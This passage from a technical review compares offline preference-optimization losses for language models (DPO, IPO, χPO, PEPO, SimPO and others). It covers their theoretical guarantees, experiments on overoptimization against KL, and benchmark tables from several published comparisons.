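Barla and colleagues report e^(2R) for χPO, but squaring χPO's error bound gives e^(4R). PEPO depends less on coverage but more on the number of possible responses, |A|. For 100-token responses, |A| is about 10^470, and the theorem would require about 7,600 models. Even with 20 possible responses, it requires 32 models at 95% confidence, while three worked best in the paper's test with 20 responses.

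The proof also has a gap for pairs missing from a model's data, where coverage matters most. It derives a pessimistic margin for pairs in the data and then uses such margins for all pairs, even though the loss does not constrain the others. If every response has its own score and no rater compared response C with another, each model leaves C's score at its starting value. The models then agree about C, so taking the minimum across them does not lower its score. In a real network, training on different data may change C's probability differently in each model, and PEPO relies on that disagreement.

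A test with three responses shows why knowing the data distribution μ matters. The best response had a probability of 0.93 under μ. When the reference also gave it 0.93, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the reference instead gave 0.9995 to a worse response, χPO treated the best response as too uncertain and failed to find it, while PEPO found it given enough data.

Barla and colleagues then trained language models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each beat its starting model, with Llama-3-70B as the judge:

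| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

Each figure comes from the method's best epoch. Over several epochs, DPO's win rate rose and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off with two or three models. Stopping DPO at its lowest held-out loss did not solve the problem, because a different checkpoint gave the best answers.

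These runs took the minimum separately for each token, used a constant shift of 0.1 and had at most four models, so they support the idea of PEPO more than its theorem. The token-level minimum was necessary because exact sampling took about 80 hours on one GPU to answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level rule. PEPO also produces a combination of models, which a developer cannot directly use as the starting point for further training.

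### Samples, reach and limited networks

HyPO is the only one of these methods that needs fresh samples during training, and the only one that directly penalizes the outputs the model has begun to produce.

| Method | Samples needed | Effect on unseen responses | Guarantee with a limited policy class |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | From the current model, throughout training | Penalizes them once they appear | KL stays bounded; quality also needs an accurate implicit reward |
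| EXPO, compositional | From the reference, before training | Weak, through forward KL | Proved only for unrestricted policies |
| EXPO, regression | None | None directly | Proved only for unrestricted policies |
| Cal-DPO | None | None directly | Assumes enough model capacity |
| GANPO | None | Indirect, through hidden states | No guarantee of quality |
| PEPO | None in training; several models when answering | Reduces them where the models disagree | Proved only for separate scores per response |
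| χPO | None | Chi-squared penalty toward the reference | Holds for general classes that contain the optimal policy, if π_ref generated the data |

Hu and colleagues argue that early stopping and similar limits do not undermine EXPO, because its derivation does not rely on an equivalence with RLHF. This is a fair defence of EXPO's motivation, but a network that shares parameters across prompts can still lose a good policy on one prompt while improving on another.

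These methods help little when the network is the problem, as the one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues shows. When one kind of comparison dominates the data, DPO converges to θ = 0.10 instead of the best value, −0.05. HyPO's penalty moves θ toward zero but never past it. EXPO's compositional loss at small λ moves θ to about 1, which lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.85. PEPO's random subsets all contain the same imbalance, so its models all make the same error.

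## What experiments comparing the losses found

In theory, the losses differ most when labels are unanimous and margins are large. When researchers have compared them and tuned β for each loss, they have mostly gotten models of similar quality. Some published comparisons show large gaps, but in those, several other things differed besides the shape of the loss.

### Six losses and one trade-off curve

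Tang and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, using a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. It provided the training labels and scored the results, so they could track true quality throughout training.

Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model for this role. They relabeled a public dataset of summaries with it, then trained a policy from Google's T5 family with each of the six losses. They tried values of β that included 0.01 and 100, used two learning rates, and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 20,000 steps. They then used the preference model to compare each checkpoint's summaries of 256 posts with those of a fixed opponent, a strong policy trained online with the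 same preference model.

The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the trained "large" policies, with 110 million parameters in one appendix and 700 million in another. A large T5 model normally has about 770 million, so the 110 million figure is probably a mistake.

For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. A difference between the raters' preferences and the judge's can't explain this overoptimization, because the same model labeled the training pairs and judged the policies' summaries. The policies either overfitted the training pairs or drifted toward summaries unlike any in those pairs.

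The six curves of win rate against KL nearly coincided, with similar peaks at about the same KL. The squared and truncated quadratic losses reached their peaks near β = 1, and most of the others near β = 10. These two losses also had the lowest KL at large β. The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is significant.

The best β for the logistic loss is uncertain. The paper puts it near 1 when describing DPO's own runs and near 10 when comparing the losses. The value near 10 is based on the 90th percentile of each run's win rates, an estimate of the run's best performance, while the value near 1 is a looser judgment of performance across training. Neighbouring values of β also gave overlapping results, since a run with a smaller β could reach the same KL and win rate in fewer steps.

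A second experiment used the original human labels and a different judge, Google's PaLM 2, which compared 2,000 summaries from each policy with the SFT model's. Nearly every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the peaks were again similar. The best β may have been lower here because of the labels. Human raters contradict each other, which limits how far training separates similar pairs. A preference model labels more consistently, so more of the restraint may have to come from β. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in their judge and opponent.

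Tang and colleagues then compared the losses directly and found them about equally good. That result is weaker evidence because they fixed β at 0.1 for every loss, and in their first experiment the losses were hard to tell apart at small β.

### Three losses at three model sizes

Rafailov, the first author of the DPO paper, led a similar study a few months later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and the hinge on ρ, which they call SLiC. They used seven values of β for each combination of model size and loss, or 63 settings in all.

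| | Tang and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Six | Logistic, squared, hinge |
| Policies | One size of T5 | Pythia with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters |
| Labels | 11-billion-parameter preference model | Human raters |
| Judge | The same preference model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Opponent | A policy trained online | The summary in the dataset |
| Training | 20,000 steps | One pass through 92,000 pairs |

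Both studies found that quality rises and then falls with KL for every loss. Rafailov and colleagues could fit the decline with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

Here R is the win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as this curve, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't favor this formula over the quadratic in d.

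The decline could start before the model had seen any pair twice. With small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of the data, about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse, so stopping them after one epoch would have been too late.

The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL than the larger models at the same β, performed worse and began to overoptimize almost immediately. They also relied more on length, in that the number of tokens in a response explained more of the variation in its log-ratio. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between KL and performance but did not eliminate the decline in performance.

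The studies disagree about IPO. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it is less prone to overoptimization than DPO and the hinge loss, which behaved alike. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline in quality. Tang and colleagues found no such advantage for IPO's squared loss when they plotted quality against KL.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to compare the losses at equal β or equal KL. In both studies, IPO had a lower KL than DPO at the same β, at least when β was large. Near the reference, IPO restrains the policy as much as DPO does with twice the β, so its KL should be lower at equal β even if both losses have the same trade-off between win rate and KL. A real advantage would be a higher win rate at the same KL. The 6.9-billion-parameter result may be such an advantage, or IPO's runs may not have moved far enough from the reference to reach the decline.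 Each win rate also comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points near 50%.

### Why the training loss does not settle the question

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the loss on held-out pairs and the win rate, or between how often ρ had the right sign and the win rate. The held-out loss is therefore a poor guide for choosing β or when to stop training. IPO showed a weak relationship across all its runs, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

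One reason is that the loss depends on ρ only through the product βρ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* compares DPO runs with different values of β, such as 0.01 and 0.03, but the same product of β and learning rate. With an optimizer that rescales gradients, ρ grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so βρ grows at the same pace across these runs. In most settings, the held-out losses ended within 0.01 nats of each other. The margins and KL divergences still differed, because a run with a smaller β needs a larger ρ to reach the same βρ. On Anthropic's noisier comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, the losses remained up to 0.03 nats apart.

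Varying β at a fixed learning rate therefore changes both how strongly the loss restrains the model and how fast the model trains. Rafailov and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their runs, which is another reason their plots against KL are easier to interpret than their plots against β.

They also checked whether falling probabilities for preferred responses explain the decline in quality. If the reference model has learned to imitate those responses, the average fall in their log-probability approximates the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ). The win rate again rose before it fell when plotted against the square root of this quantity, so quality improved with some loss of probability and declined only when the loss was larger.

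### The SimPO benchmark table

Many readers know the losses from a benchmark table in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), especially its rows for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from this model, scored them with a small reward model and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They later repeated the comparison with labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM.

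| Measure, in percent | Before | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 26.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 25.3 | 37.9 | 35.6 | 27.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 30.5 | 26.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 66.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, ArmoRM labels | 26.0 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 33.9 |
| Arena-Hard, ArmoRM labels | 22.3 | 35.2 | 36.6 | 29.3 |
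| School mathematics, ArmoRM labels | 68.7 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 68.2 |

In the first row, DPO's logistic loss scores above the squared loss, and both score far above SLiC-HF's hinge loss. The comparison with SLiC-HF doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge, because SLiC-HF also drops the reference policy and adds a supervised term. The supervised term may account for much of the gap. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, its length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while its mathematics score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. SLiC-HF also has weak chat scores and almost no drop in mathematics, so a developer who cared most about mathematics would rank the methods in the opposite order.

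Wu, Huang and colleagues' comparison for RePO has the same SLiC-HF scores on three of its four models, so it probably isn't independent evidence against the hinge. Those scores seem to come from Meng and colleagues, who tried four values of λ and apparently four thresholds. If so, the scores aren't low because SLiC-HF was left untuned.

The gap between DPO and IPO is harder to attribute to a single cause, though length is one possible cause. The two models' answers differed in average length by only about 5%, but correcting for length raised DPO's lead from 2.3 points to 4.7. Each raw win rate has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the uncorrected 2.3-point lead could easily be noise.

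Tuning also complicates the comparison. Meng and colleagues searched over four learning rates for every method and tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. For IPO, they tried four values of τ, which set target margins of 50, 5, 1 and 0.5 nats. DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like IPO with a target of 20 nats, but the IPO search included no targets between 5 and 50.

The data also suit DPO better, because pairing the best response with the worst violates IPO's assumption that responses are drawn independently. Yet better labels nearly closed the gap between the two methods, even though the pairs were formed the same way. They raised IPO's length-controlled score by 11 points, more than twice its earlier gap to DPO, and put IPO ahead on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm matters less with a strong starting model and good data.

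The ranking also changed from model to model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SLiC-HF beat IPO by 24.1 to 20.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. All four comparisons took their prompts from the same dataset, UltraFeedback.

Even if every method in this table were perfectly tuned, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the regularizer, because the table gives only one score per method, at an unknown KL. Meng and colleagues measured KL only for DPO and SimPO, and only on preferred responses. IPO could have the same trade-off curve between score and KL as DPO, and score lower only because its chosen setting put it at a different point on that curve.

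### Comparisons with wider tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight offline losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. For each loss, they used the same two-stage training and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates. Their models included Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter model won 91.2% of comparisons after training with DPO and 91.4% after training with IPO, up from 35.6% after SFT. Seven of the eight losses produced win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 test posts, each of these win rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and win rates this close to 100% leave little room to show a difference between losses.

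The harder test used general instructions. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0% with DPO and 19.1% with IPO. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of all eight losses. Meng and colleagues had found IPO more than 3 points behind DPO with the same base model and the same two datasets. The wider search is a likely reason for the reversal, though the two groups' pipelines may differ in other ways.

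Gorbatovski and colleagues found one difference that remained after tuning. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between two responses. The other four losses are pointwise and push each response toward its own target, though one of them, Cal-DPO, also has a pairwise term. On the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on each measure. This split was the most extreme of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, which gives p = 1/70, or 0.014. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed.

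A shift common to all responses to a prompt changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that correcting this shift takes up capacity the model could have used on difficult pairs. This would matter most for tasks of medium difficulty, since easy tasks leave capacity to spare and neither kind of loss works on very hard ones.

That raises doubts about Cal-DPO, whose squared terms penalize such shifts. It scored 15.2% on Arena-Hard, nearly 4 points below DPO, although its developers had reported clear gains over DPO. Fixing the scale of the implicit reward did not improve ordinary answers in this comparison, but it may still protect against failures that a chat benchmark doesn't detect.

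*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark, for 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. IPO averaged 52.4% and DPO 49.8%. The p-value for this difference was 0.06, far above the significance threshold of 0.0026 after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO had the largest lead over DPO, 4.1 points, but that difference was not significant either. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so a comparison with one run per method could have produced almost any order among the leading variants.

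The choice between DPO and IPO has therefore made little difference to benchmark scores once researchers tune β and the learning rate. There is less evidence on other losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test a hinge, EXO or f-PO, and the newest models they used date from 2024. For the hinge on ρ, the best evidence still comes from the two summarization studies and from Wu and colleagues' test on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, where it scored 2 to 3 points higher than DPO.

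### What matched KL leaves out

Comparing losses at equal KL shows which one gives better responses for a given amount of drift from the reference model. Both the win rate and the KL estimate come from responses sampled from the policy, so rare failures hardly affect them.

Suppose a trained policy writes gibberish once in 1,000 responses. A test with 256 responses has a 77% chance of containing no gibberish, and a test with one response to each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a 45% chance. If the reference model gives that gibberish a probability of e^(−500), it adds only about 0.5 nats to the true reverse KL. Two policies could therefore have the same measured KL and win rate even if only one of them sometimes writes gibberish.

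Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by using a task small enough to list every possible output. A policy chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, which gives 27 sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three of these sequences and then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

All three losses moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside the preference pair, and the two sequences in the pair often lost much of theirs. IPO's finite target did not prevent this, and the pattern was similar at every β. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately used only one preference, an extreme shortage of data, to exaggerate the effect. When they repeated the DPO runs at β = 0.1, the amount of probability that ended up on the unseen sequences varied from run to run.
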